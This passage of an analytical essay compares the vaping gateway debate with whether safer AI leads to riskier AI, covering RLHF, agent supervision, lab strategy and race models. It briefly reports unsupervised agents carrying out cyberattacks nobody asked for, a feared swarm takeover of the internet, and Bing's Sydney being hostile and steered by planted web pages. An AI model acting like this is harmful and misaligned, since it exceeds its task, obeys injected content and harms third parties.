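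Counting studies also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Fourteen of the 21 used surveys that other studies in the group also used. The economist Michael Pesko, a co-author of the review, had co-written at least six of the twelve studies that found significantly less smoking. The review declares this, and Pesko took no part in assessing the studies. His declared funding came from public bodies, charities and a university institute.

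Some of the twelve can also be read differently. Harrell and colleagues found that smoking among American teenagers fell by 0.75 percentage points a year from 2002 to 2013, by 1.64 points in the following year, and by only 0.37 points a year from 2015 to 2019. Begh and colleagues counted this as a finding of less smoking because of the sudden drop, but someone who believes vaping is a gateway to smoking could point to the slower decline afterwards.

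However, the slower decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is measured in percentage points. A fall from 12 to 11.25 per cent cuts smoking by a sixteenth, while a fall from 4 to 3.6 per cent is smaller in points but cuts it by a tenth. Proportionally, smoking fell faster once vaping became common. Selya cites a study by Levy and colleagues, which found that smoking among American students in their last year of school fell by 4.6 per cent a year from 2004 to 2013 and by 14.1 per cent a year from 2014 to 2017.

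Selya and Floe Foxon estimated how much diversion would explain such trends. They concluded that vaping had kept about 55 per cent of the young people who tried it from becoming established smokers within three years. That figure depends on what would have happened without vapes, so it is too high if some other change made smoking less popular at the same time. Selya replies that a 2009 American tobacco law can explain only part of the faster decline, and that youth smoking also fell faster in countries with different rules.

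### What happened when states taxed or restricted vapes

American states introduced taxes and sales rules at different times, which gives researchers something closer to an experiment. They can compare how smoking changed in states that acted with how it changed over the same years in states that didn't. If smoking fell by three percentage points in the first group and five in the second, they would attribute the two-point difference to the policy. This avoids much of the confounding in cohort studies, because a new tax doesn't change how many teenagers like taking risks. The comparison assumes that smoking would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the policy.

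Abigail Friedman and Pesko used this method to study vape taxes and smoking among 18- to 25-year-olds from 2010 to 2019. After they accounted for other differences, each $1 of vape tax was associated with a rise of 3.7 percentage points in recent smoking (margin of error 1.3 to 6.1). Daily smoking rose by 2.5 points, just short of statistical significance. Without those adjustments, the taxes would have appeared to work well, since 12.8 per cent of young adults had recently smoked in states with a vape tax, compared with 15.6 per cent in states without one.

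A related study of school students also found that vape taxes increased smoking, though by less. In one national survey, each $1 of tax raised smoking by 1.3 percentage points. A second survey gave a similar estimate, but its margin of error included a fall of more than two points.

Studies disagree on whether bans on selling vapes to minors increase smoking. Friedman found that these bans raised smoking by 0.9 points among 12- to 17-year-olds, and Pesko and colleagues found a rise of 3.1 points in another survey. But Abouk and Adams found that smoking among students in their last year of school fell by two points, from an average of about 16 per cent. Begh and colleagues rated that study as having a critical risk of bias, and the other two as having a moderate risk. Another study by Pesko and colleagues found that the bans led more under-18s to start smoking, but found no sign that the effect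 lasted once they were old enough to buy vapes.

If raising the price of vapes increases smoking, that is strong evidence that vapes replaced more smoking than they caused, at least in the United States in the 2010s. But many 18- to 25-year-olds already smoked, and a tax on vapes may have made it harder for them to quit. The result therefore doesn't show how vaping affects people who have never smoked.

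### Why falling smoking rates don't rule out a gateway

Supporters of e-cigarettes often point out that youth smoking has kept falling, even as Juul use surged in American schools. This rules out a gateway effect large enough to reverse the decline, but not a smaller one.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 teenagers would smoke if e-cigarettes didn't exist. If vaping diverts 40 of them from smoking and leads 10 others to smoke, 70 teenagers smoke. Vaping has reduced smoking by 30 per cent, even though one in seven of the smokers smokes because of it. Suppose instead that vaping diverts nobody, and that taxes and campaigns alone would have cut the number of smokers from 100 to 50. If vaping leads 10 others to smoke, 60 teenagers smoke. Smoking has fallen by 40 per cent, but it would have fallen by 50 per cent without vaping.

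Selya accepts that the evidence can't exclude a small gateway effect. An English study that she cites as evidence against a large effect shows how hard it is to put an upper limit on its size. The study compared changes in vaping and smoking among young people from 2007 to 2018 and found no link between them. For 18- to 24-year-olds, the data favoured no effect over even a very small increase in smoking. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the data could exclude only a rise of more than 0.31 percentage points in regular smoking for each 1 per cent rise in vaping, so a fairly large gateway effect remains possible in that age group.

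The harm also depends on how much these young people go on to smoke. The US National Academies examined ten cohort studies in 2018, and eight of them measured only whether people had ever tried a cigarette, in some cases even a single puff. According to another study, about two thirds of young people who try smoking never become regular smokers. So even if the whole threefold link were causal, g would be smaller than the early figures imply. But some studies with stricter measures also find a link. In one, 10 per cent of young people who had vaped went on to smoke daily, compared with 3 per cent of those who hadn't, though Begh and colleagues judged its risk of bias to be critical.

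### Glantz's case for the gateway

Stanton Glantz, the e-cigarette critic discussed above, is a retired professor of medicine who spent 45 years at the University of California, San Francisco. He argues in *The evidence for the ecig gateway to smoking keeps piling up* that no single study is perfect but that together they are convincing. He pooled the cohort studies that Begh and colleagues had declined to combine and got an odds ratio of 3.07, about the same as the typical figure in Golder and colleagues' review. He thinks so many similar results from different places and years are unlikely to be an accident.

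Even if the association between vaping and later smoking isn't due to chance, it may not be causal. Scientists value consistent results because different flaws in different studies tend to cancel out, but a flaw that all the studies share does not. If most of them measure risk-taking poorly, pooling them makes the estimate more precise without removing the error.

Glantz accuses Begh and colleagues of setting standards that no study could meet. He calls this and "obsessing about 'causality'" a long-standing tobacco industry strategy. Some of the researchers he criticises also wrote the Cochrane reviews that favour e-cigarettes for quitting, but none of them declares money from tobacco or e-cigarette companies. In any case, regulators can't ignore causation, because keeping vapes from a teenager prevents smoking only if vaping would have caused it.

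Sam Egger and Martin McKee listed 17 objections to how the review judged the quality of studies. They argued that cohort studies are among the best ways to establish cause and effect without a trial. Hartmann-Boyce, Begh and colleagues replied in *Response to comment from Egger and McKee* that a hidden shared trait can bias any number of cohort studies, so researchers should look for agreement between different kinds of study. They also said that a different rating method would have changed their confidence in the findings but not the findings themselves. That is true of the count of 12 studies against 2, but not of their observation that the better studies tended to find less smoking, because that depends on which studies they rated as better.

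### What the studies of 2026 add

Two new analyses reach opposite conclusions. In *E-cigarette Use and Subsequent Tobacco Smoking Initiation*, Kaur, Goel and colleagues (2026) combined 13 systematic reviews and estimated that non-smokers who vape have 3.1 times the odds of starting to smoke, or 2.7 times among adolescents. They take this as support for the gateway hypothesis, but rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. Their estimate confirms a well-established association but adds little evidence about its cause, because the underlying studies are of the same kind as those that established it.

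Foxon and Niaura (2026), in *Logistic regression is not enough*, tried to get closer to the causal effect of vaping on smoking. They analyzed American survey data on 6,824 adolescents from 2015 to 2018, when vaping was growing fast, using a statistical model that can handle complicated relationships between traits. For each teenager, the model predicted the number of days of smoking in a month with and without vaping. Among those who had already tried smoking, vaping reduced the predicted number by about two days. Among those who hadn't, it changed the number by less than one day, which Foxon and Niaura consider too little to matter. They conclude that the gateway effect "disappears". Foxon, like Selya, works for Pinney Associates.

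But an average of less than one day can hide a gateway effect in a small group. If vaping led 3 per cent of these teenagers to smoke on 20 days a month and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.6 days, even though those 3 per cent would be well on the way to regular smoking. The model also corrects only for traits that the survey recorded, as Foxon and Niaura acknowledge, so an unrecorded trait could still distort the result.

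Rogelberg (2026), in *Vaping was supposed to get people off smoking*, reports that some e-cigarette users are switching to cigarettes to try to quit vaping, a reason that older theories didn't anticipate. If any of them had never smoked before, vaping would have been a gateway to smoking for them. Better information about the relative risk of the two products might prevent such switching without any new restriction on vapes.

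### What would settle the question

The ideal test would randomly assign young non-smokers to vape or not and follow them for years. National Elf Service's *Is vaping really a gateway to smoking?* explains that nobody will run such a trial because researchers can't ethically give an addictive product to children who don't use it. Stephen Burgess, a Cambridge statistician who commented on Golder and colleagues' review, thinks conclusive evidence may never arrive.

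Begh and colleagues suggest Mendelian randomisation as one substitute. People inherit genes more or less at random, so if carriers of a gene variant that makes people more likely to vape also smoked more, vaping might be the cause. But the variant would have to affect smoking only through vaping, and there is evidence that some of the same genes incline people towards both.

Better natural experiments look more promising. Researchers could study a sudden change in the price or availability of vapes, publish their method before seeing the results, and track young people who had never smoked separately from those who had. They would need to follow both groups into their mid-twenties, to distinguish a few experimental cigarettes from a habit, and to cover more countries, since 98 of the 126 studies that Begh and colleagues reviewed were American. If never-smokers who lost easy access to vapes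 then smoked less than their counterparts elsewhere, that would be good evidence that vaping leads young people to smoke, and if they smoked more, that would be good evidence that vaping had kept some of them from smoking.

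## Whether safer AI leads on to riskier AI

If vaping leads some teenagers to smoke, it does so mostly by changing their habits and tastes. A safer AI system could lead to riskier AI in the same way, because a company used to a supervised agent may come to want an unsupervised one. But a safer system can also change what developers build. It may make people willing to pay for AI, and its developer may spend the revenue on a stronger model. People who believe a system is safe may also use it more or trust it with more dangerous work.

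The evidence on whether safer AI leads to riskier AI consists of a few episodes, some mathematical models and a lot of argument. It is weaker than the evidence on vaping, which includes surveys that follow thousands of teenagers.

### Safety work that makes AI sell

A technique that makes a model do what people want also makes it worth paying for. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and pick the better ones. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

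Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a basic method that researchers had to get working before they could study harder problems in controlling AI. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained partly with RLHF, and investment in AI surged.

Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). His main critic in the discussion that followed thought ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, because it let OpenAI stop the chatbot from making the kind of controversial remarks that had caused earlier chatbots to fail.

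Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could talk to it, and because the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since 2020. He thought that training the model on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF, and that other researchers would soon have adopted RLHF anyway.

Their estimates were closer than they first seemed. The critic put all spending on AI in 2023 at roughly $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, an estimate Christiano was willing to accept. He guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money was going to the companies most intent on building it.

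Microsoft then released a chatbot called Sydney in its Bing search engine, and it became notorious for its hostility to users. The critic argued that Microsoft had apparently used the next best method instead of RLHF, and that the resulting product was not commercially viable. This is close to the ideal comparison, but it relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted web pages to steer it, so RLHF was not the only difference from ChatGPT.

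The critic was probably right that RLHF helped make chatbots profitable. But that also supports Christiano's point about other researchers, because companies have a strong incentive to find a method that makes their product much more profitable. Regulators therefore have less reason to worry about speeding up AI when they promote safety features that customers want, since companies will build those anyway. Customers rarely pay for features such as monitoring for misuse, so these features need more promotion and are also less likely to attract investment.

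### From tools to agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only advise people will lose out to systems that act. Having a person approve each action is slow and expensive. An agent can also choose what information to gather and what calculations to run, which should make it better at the task.

Suppose a supervised agent proposes 400 actions a day, and an employee spends a minute checking each one, or nearly seven hours in total. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, the employee catches about two mistakes a week, and a manager will be tempted to drop the checks. The company has already connected the agent to its files and customer accounts, so the manager only has to change a setting to remove the supervision.

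*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's unsupervised agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

But Gwern's argument does not show that tools lead to agents. If competition favours agents, companies will adopt them whether or not anyone promoted supervised tools first. In the terms of the vaping dispute, competition would then be a common cause of the adoption of both. There is a gateway effect only if companies that began with supervised agents adopt unsupervised ones sooner, or in greater numbers, than they otherwise would have.

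Experience with supervision could also make later use safer. Unlike a company that starts with an unsupervised agent, a company that has checked 100,000 of its agent's actions has a record of where the agent goes wrong. It might stop checking routine edits but still require a person to approve payments.

### Safety-minded laboratories at the frontier

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because some dangers may appear only in them. Training such models is very expensive, so Anthropic sells access to them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he added that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build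 it.

Supporters of this strategy think a careful laboratory can pay for safety research and try out practices that other companies then copy. They also think that if it gets several months ahead of its rivals, it can spend that time making its systems safe, and that it can avoid speeding up the race by never releasing anything more advanced than its competitors have. Anthropic at first did something like this. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it until 2023, after ChatGPT had come out.

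Critics answer that a new competitor makes everyone hurry. One guessed in 2023 that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a rival. That figure is probably too high, because releasing a product three months early doesn't speed up the research behind it by three months.

Critics also argue that such a laboratory weakens support for slowing down, because it needs investors and talented staff and would struggle to attract either while loudly calling for limits on its own work. Amodei still says the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

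In 2026, however, some of the most prominent calls to slow down came from inside the laboratories. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 laboratory employees, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. In September Amodei called outright for a slower pace. This counts against the simplest form of the charge. A critic can still reply that the support came late, since Amodei says AI had begun to advance drastically faster that summer.

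A careful laboratory may also be unable to act on its concern. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company feels able to slow down alone. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous writer CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, but also thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

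Better safety practices don't necessarily slow AI companies down. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled three companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If every company had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance would fall to about 54 per cent. A common limit on research would reduce it to about 4 per cent, largely by lengthening the most dangerous period from 18 months to 69.

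The 75 per cent is an assumption, so the comparison between policies is more informative than these figures, which are not forecasts. When one company in the model slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the result is much worse than under a common rule. Adding another company makes the existing ones race harder. In a version where each additional company brings a danger of its own, the existing companies may slow down somewhat, but total risk still rises. But the added company is no more careful than the others, so the model doesn't show whether a more careful one would do more good than harm.

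A government that subsidizes a safer product also strengthens its developer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably promote safety unless those developers are much more safety-conscious than their competitors. Nobody can yet rank the leading models by their risk of misalignment, so a regulator would struggle to show that this condition holds. But the subsidy may be too small to matter. A $100 million contract would add only 1 per cent to a $10 billion research budget.

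### The staged release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model.

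An opponent of harm reduction might argue that restricted access acted as a gateway, because it made a dangerous model seem acceptable and the public had something similar within two months. A supporter would answer that defenders got a head start and that the public version came with protections.

The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. As a rough estimate, Anthropic's rivals would have matched Mythos around November if they kept to the trend. Anthropic waited about two of those seven months before selling a similar model to everyone. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei later said that the company had held Mythos back for four months, so he must have been counting from before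 April or to some time after June. Even a four-month wait would have ended three months before the trend caught up.

Whether the restricted stage increased risk depends on what Anthropic would have done without it. If the company would have released Mythos to everyone in April, the restriction reduced risk. If it would have kept the model to itself, Project Glasswing may have helped lead to Fable 5. A general release seems more likely, since Anthropic earns its money by selling access to its models, but this is a guess.

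The restricted release did not make everyone complacent either. In June, Amodei cited Mythos as proof that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance, and urged governments to prepare for biological risks next.

### Heavier use of systems that seem safe

People may respond to a safer system by giving it more work, which is the risk compensation described earlier for cars. They may also give it more dangerous work. Suppose an agent drafts invoices and makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 tasks, at a cost of $1,000. The expected loss is $1 per task. A new safeguard cuts mistakes to one in 5,000, so the company lets the agent make payments, where a mistake costs $50,000. The expected loss is now $10 per task, even though the agent makes mistakes only a fifth as often.

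If the company bears this loss itself, it may still have made a good decision, because letting an agent handle payments could save more than $10 each time. Extra use is a problem for a regulator mainly when it harms other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

Competition can make risk compensation stronger among AI developers than among drivers, according to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, which presents an interactive model of AI competition. A developer that takes more risk may beat its rivals, while a driver with a seat belt gains little from speeding.

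### How a safety improvement can raise risk in a race

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between states, shows that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. A simplified example with two developers illustrates how.

Two developers are in a race. Each can release a cautious version of a new system, which has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, or a powerful version, which has a 20 per cent chance. If there is a disaster, each developer loses 100. If there is no disaster, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses 30. The powerful version always beats the cautious one. If both developers choose the same version, each has an even chance of winning.

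If both developers are cautious, the chance of a disaster is 2 per cent and each has an expected loss of about 17. If one switched to the powerful version, it would be sure to beat its rival, but the chance of a disaster would rise to about 21 per cent and its expected loss to 21, so both stay cautious.

Now suppose that safety research halves the risk of the powerful version to 10 per cent. Switching brings an expected loss of only 11, so each developer has a reason to switch. Once one has switched, the other expects to lose 38 if it stays cautious and 31 if it follows. Both end up using the powerful version, and the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, almost ten times what it was before the research.

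The result depends on how badly each developer wants to avoid losing:

| Risk of the powerful version | Total risk if losing costs 30 | Total risk if losing costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% (both cautious) | 36% (both powerful) |
| 10% | 19% (both powerful) | 19% (both powerful) |
| 1% | 2% (both powerful) | 2% (both powerful) |

When the penalty for losing is 60, both developers already use the powerful version, so any improvement in its safety reduces the total risk. When the penalty is 30, the same research removes their reason to avoid the powerful version. The total risk then returns to its original level only if the powerful version's risk falls from 20 to 1 per cent.

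The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is more realistic because the players learn about the technology over time and can wait until they understand it better. In one example, losing is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster. As the most powerful version becomes safer, the lowest total risk the players can reach jumps upwards twice, first when that version's risk falls below about 20 per cent and again when it falls below about 17 per cent.

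The result holds only under certain conditions. A disaster must be worse for each player than losing the race, or fear of it would not restrain them. The cautious version must be safe enough, and its chance of success must be neither very high nor very low. The improvement in the powerful version must be large enough to tempt the players to use it, but too small to make it safe. The formal proof covers players who are level, and numerical calculations suggest the result also holds when one is ahead.

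Modeling Cooperation, whose web app uses a related model, thinks safety improvements are highly unlikely to raise total risk in practice, because that result depends on restrictive assumptions. It thinks competition is more likely to cancel some or all of the benefit. Companies already taking as much risk as is useful to them won't respond by taking more, so for them safety improvements always reduce risk. This suggests that regulators should be most suspicious of small improvements when developers are somewhat careful. Anthropic's handling of Mythos fits that description, since the company held back a powerful model and released a similar one once it had safeguards.

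The kind of safety research matters too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose systems become dangerous when the leader's capability exceeds a safe level, which rises over time. The firms race when the danger of exceeding that level is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either in between. Research that reduces this danger therefore encourages racing, much as in the example above. But research that makes the safe level rise faster encourages restraint, because firms give up less progress by waiting for safety to catch up.

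Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by making a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over a riskier one. This is close to the case for harm reduction, but in the example above the safer version would also have to be good enough to compete. With the powerful version's risk at 10 per cent, a developer would switch to it even if the cautious version were perfectly safe, because the developer would expect to lose 10 instead of 15. If the cautious version could beat the powerful one 30 per cent of the time, both developers would stay with the cautious version.

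A regulator who helps one developer should also consider how the others might respond. Stafford and colleagues find that a capable competitor that has fallen behind may cut corners if it badly wants to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result with human players. They chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing when the game would end, and falling behind drove them to unsafe choices. If a government gives a careful developer a large advantage, its rivals may become more reckless.

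In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. But real companies publish late and keep much secret. The model also covers only catastrophes caused by the race itself, so it doesn't justify ignoring the misuse of open-weight models.

### Telling a gateway from a common cause

Demand for cheap, capable automation could drive both safer and riskier AI. If so, restricting the safer system would not slow the riskier one, and a company's move from the safer system to the riskier one would be very weak evidence that the first led to the second.

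A government could test this on users with a lottery. Suppose 200 companies apply for a subsidised supervised agent and 100 get one. Two years later, 30 of the 100 that lost the lottery are running unsupervised agents. If 30 of the winners are too, a common cause explains the pattern. If 45 are, the supervised agent probably acted as a gateway, and if only 15 are, it probably displaced the riskier kind. The lottery avoids the main weakness of the vaping studies because chance decides who gets the safer product.

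Heavier use would be even easier to test. A developer could add a safeguard for all its customers, so that nobody goes without the protection, but tell only half of them, chosen at random. If the customers who knew about it gave their agents more access than the others, the reason must have been their belief that the system was safer.

Neither test would detect effects on the whole industry. If revenue from supervised agents pays for a more dangerous model, that model reaches both the winners and the losers of the lottery. There is only one AI industry to observe, so evidence of industry-wide effects will probably be as disputed as the evidence on ChatGPT.

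Some comparisons between developers can still help. DeepSeek's models won many users although they complied with almost all malicious requests in CAISI's tests, which suggests that demand for AI doesn't depend much on refusals. But these models were also trained to follow instructions, so their popularity doesn't show whether AI would have sold so well without that training. A regulator could also check whether developers' spending on new models follows their sales. If developers with falling sales keep training larger models on investors' money, revenue from safer products isn't driving that training.

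When a developer releases a model in stages, the most useful evidence is its reason for ending the restricted stage. If Anthropic chose 9 June because its safeguards had just passed their tests, better safeguards led to a powerful model reaching the public sooner. If it chose that date because a rival was about to release a similar model, competition prompted the release, and the public would soon have had such a model anyway.

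## The precautionary objections

The calculations so far need numbers that nobody has for AI and that researchers still dispute for vaping. A regulator who has to decide anyway can use the best available estimate or follow the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it. Opponents of harm reduction often appeal to this principle, but its versions differ so much that two people can invoke it to support opposite policies.

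### Three versions of the principle

The mildest version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under its Principle 15, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle doesn't specify which of those measures a government should choose.

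A stronger version shifts the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, puts the burden on whoever proposes an activity, so a company would have to show that its product is safe before selling it. How strict this requirement is depends largely on whether "safe" means an absolute standard or a relative one, under which the product need only be at least as safe as a named comparator.

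Under the third version, if an option could end in catastrophic and irreversible harm, and nobody can say how likely that is, the regulator should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. It would be absurd to apply it everywhere, since a person who did would never cross a road. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), therefore defends it only when the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities and cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and when the other options have outcomes that are both realistic and unacceptable.

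### Whether the principle forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle rules out every option, including the precaution itself. For example, a rule against doing anything that might cause serious harm would forbid selling e-cigarettes, because they might cause disease, but it would also forbid banning them, because smokers who would have switched may die of smoking instead. Sunstein thinks such a rule seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks, usually the new ones, and overlook others.

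Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), replies that this objection defeats only a badly stated rule. A usable version must specify how serious the harm must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what response it calls for. That same version must not also count against the precaution it recommends. Among the precautions that pass this test, the regulator should prefer the one that costs least.

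A rule that restricts anything with a scientifically plausible way of causing serious disease can count against both e-cigarettes and a ban on them. If a ban would keep people smoking, it has a well-established way of causing serious disease, so it fails the test. An age limit passes much more easily. Steel's defence works, but a regulator who accepts it can't invoke precaution without first working out what the precaution would do. Sunstein later accepted a narrower principle against catastrophes in *Laws of Fear* (2005), so he and Steel are closer than their arguments suggest.

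### The case against e-cigarettes

In December 2023 the World Health Organization (WHO) made the precautionary case against e-cigarettes and called on governments to act urgently. It argued that nobody had shown that e-cigarettes sold as consumer products help people quit smoking across a whole population, and that their long-term effects were not fully understood. It said countries that allowed them should ban all flavours, limit the nicotine and tax them.

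A 2014 WHO report describes a second worry, that vaping may make smoking normal again. Years of smoking bans had made it unusual to see anyone exhale a cloud in a café. If vaping brings that sight back, smoking may become more attractive, even to people who never vape.

Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council took a similar view in 2017, when it advised authorities to minimise harm and protect young people until there was evidence that e-cigarettes were safe, of good quality and effective. The country's later prescription rule also put the burden of proof on the product. In 2022 the council added that e-cigarettes have no health benefit for people who don't smoke.

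That last point is true and helps explain why countries with similar evidence disagree. Berridge and colleagues found that governments justified very different policies by appealing to precaution or to harm reduction, depending on whose risk they had in mind. The Australian council was thinking mainly of a teenager who has never smoked, for whom no benefit would offset any unknown harm. A middle-aged smoker would lose by switching only if the unknown harm of vaping were as great as the known harm of smoking, which the biomarker studies make very unlikely.

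### Companies that profit from the claim of lower risk

The WHO also accuses the tobacco industry of funding misleading evidence that its newer products reduce harm, and of using those products to gain access to governments while it continues to sell cigarettes. Cigarette companies have invested in harm reduction. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for twelve years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, but the WHO refused to work with the foundation. In 2018 Altria, which makes Marlboro cigarettes for the American market, paid $12.8 billion for 35 per cent of the e-cigarette company Juul.

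A company that sells only vapes gains as much when a teenager who has never smoked starts vaping as when a smoker switches. A company that also sells cigarettes loses a cigarette customer whenever a smoker switches completely, and may earn most from people who buy both. Neither company has a commercial reason to limit its sales to smokers who will switch. Vapes can therefore be less risky than cigarettes, as the companies claim, and still be marketed in ways that waste much of the benefit.

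AI developers also benefit from claims about safety, including promises about what they will do later. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its technology outran its safeguards, that Meta and OpenAI later made similar promises to stop development, and that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. Anthropic's temporary restriction of Mythos is at least a partial exception. Still, a company can promise to stop later without changing anything it does today, and the promise may persuade a government to leave it alone.

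### The reply that caution can also kill

The best-known answer to the precautionary case comes from the Royal College of Physicians' 2016 report *Nicotine without Smoke*. The College accepted that a cautious approach to e-cigarettes might reduce avoidable harms, such as exposure to toxins or young people moving on to cigarettes. But if caution also makes e-cigarettes more expensive, harder to get, less pleasant or less effective, or discourages companies from improving them, it "causes harm by perpetuating smoking" (quoted in Bates, 2018, *The principle of proportionality*). The College admitted that the right balance is difficult to find. In *Tobacco Harm Reduction (Part One)*, the economist Irvine (2020) argues more generally that rejecting a new technology because it carries some risk doesn't always minimise the risk to society.

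Bates, writing in a tobacco trade magazine, goes further and objects to any rule that makes a company predict how its product will affect a whole population. The effect also depends on rivals' prices and products, among other things, so Bates considers it "completely unknowable in advance" and wants regulators to watch for it after the product goes on sale. He is right that certainty is impossible, since even the published models of vaping contradict one another after years of data. But regulators who wait until a product is on sale find out how much it attracts teenagers only after teenagers have started using it, as happened in the United States with Juul and high-school students.

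The College's argument depends on the fact, which neither side disputes, that cigarettes were already on sale everywhere. By the WHO's own estimate, tobacco kills more than seven million people a year. A regulator who blocks a substitute for cigarettes therefore has a good idea of what will happen to the people who would have used it.

### How the answer changes for AI

All three worries about e-cigarettes have counterparts in AI. Nobody knows the long-term effects of relying on supervised agents, their spread may make it seem normal to let software act for people, and their developers profit from calling them safe.

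The College's reply applies only partly to AI. It holds for unsupervised agents and open-weight models that people already use, because heavy duties on supervised services could leave more people using those agents and models instead. But the most dangerous AI systems may not exist yet. If so, they are not already causing deaths that excessive caution would prolong, and it may still be possible to prevent them from being built.

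An example shows how much depends on this. A regulator can allow only a safer system, allow both the safer and a riskier one, or allow neither. The figures below are invented units of harm, and rest on these assumptions:

- The safer system does 10 units of harm on the best estimate and 50 in the worst case.
- If the riskier system is legal alongside the safer one, it does 60 units. If it is illegal but people can still get it, it does 20 units when they have the safer system as a legal alternative and 70 when they don't.
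- If the riskier system doesn't exist yet, nobody has measured its harm, and in the worst case it does 1,000 units.
- Allowing neither system costs 20 units in lost benefits.

In each cell, the first number is the best estimate and the second is the worst case.

| The regulator allows | Riskier system already in use | Not built yet, and a ban would work | Not built yet, but others will build it despite a ban |
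|---|---|---|---|
| Only the safer system | 30 / 70 | 10 / 50 | 30 / 1,050 |
| Both | 70 / 110 | 70 / 1,050 | 70 / 1,050 |
| Neither | 90 / 90 | 20 / 20 | 90 / 1,020 |

When the riskier system is already in use, allowing only the safer one is best on both counts. The situation with tobacco is similar.

If a ban would work, allowing neither system would lead to a harm of 20. Allowing the safer system would lead to a harm of 10 on the best estimate and 50 in the worst case, so it is better than a ban on the best estimate but worse in the worst case. Someone willing to use probabilities can choose between the two policies by estimating p, the chance that the worst case comes true. The safer system's expected harm is 10 + 40p, so a ban is better when p is above 25 per cent.

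If others will build the riskier system anyway, a catastrophe is possible whatever the regulator does. In this case maximin recommends allowing neither system, because the worst-case harm is slightly lower (1,020 rather than 1,050). But on the best estimate, allowing neither does three times as much harm as allowing only the safer one. Sunstein's objection is therefore strong here, since comparing worst cases is useless when every option has almost the same one.

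The versions of the principle give these answers:

| Version of the principle | Already in use | A ban would work | Others will build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty is no excuse, but measures must be worth their cost | Only the safer | Only the safer | Only the safer |
| The seller must prove the system safe in itself | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| The seller must prove it safer than what people would otherwise use | Only the safer | Neither | Only the safer |
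| Avoid the worst outcome | Only the safer | Neither | Neither, by a small margin |

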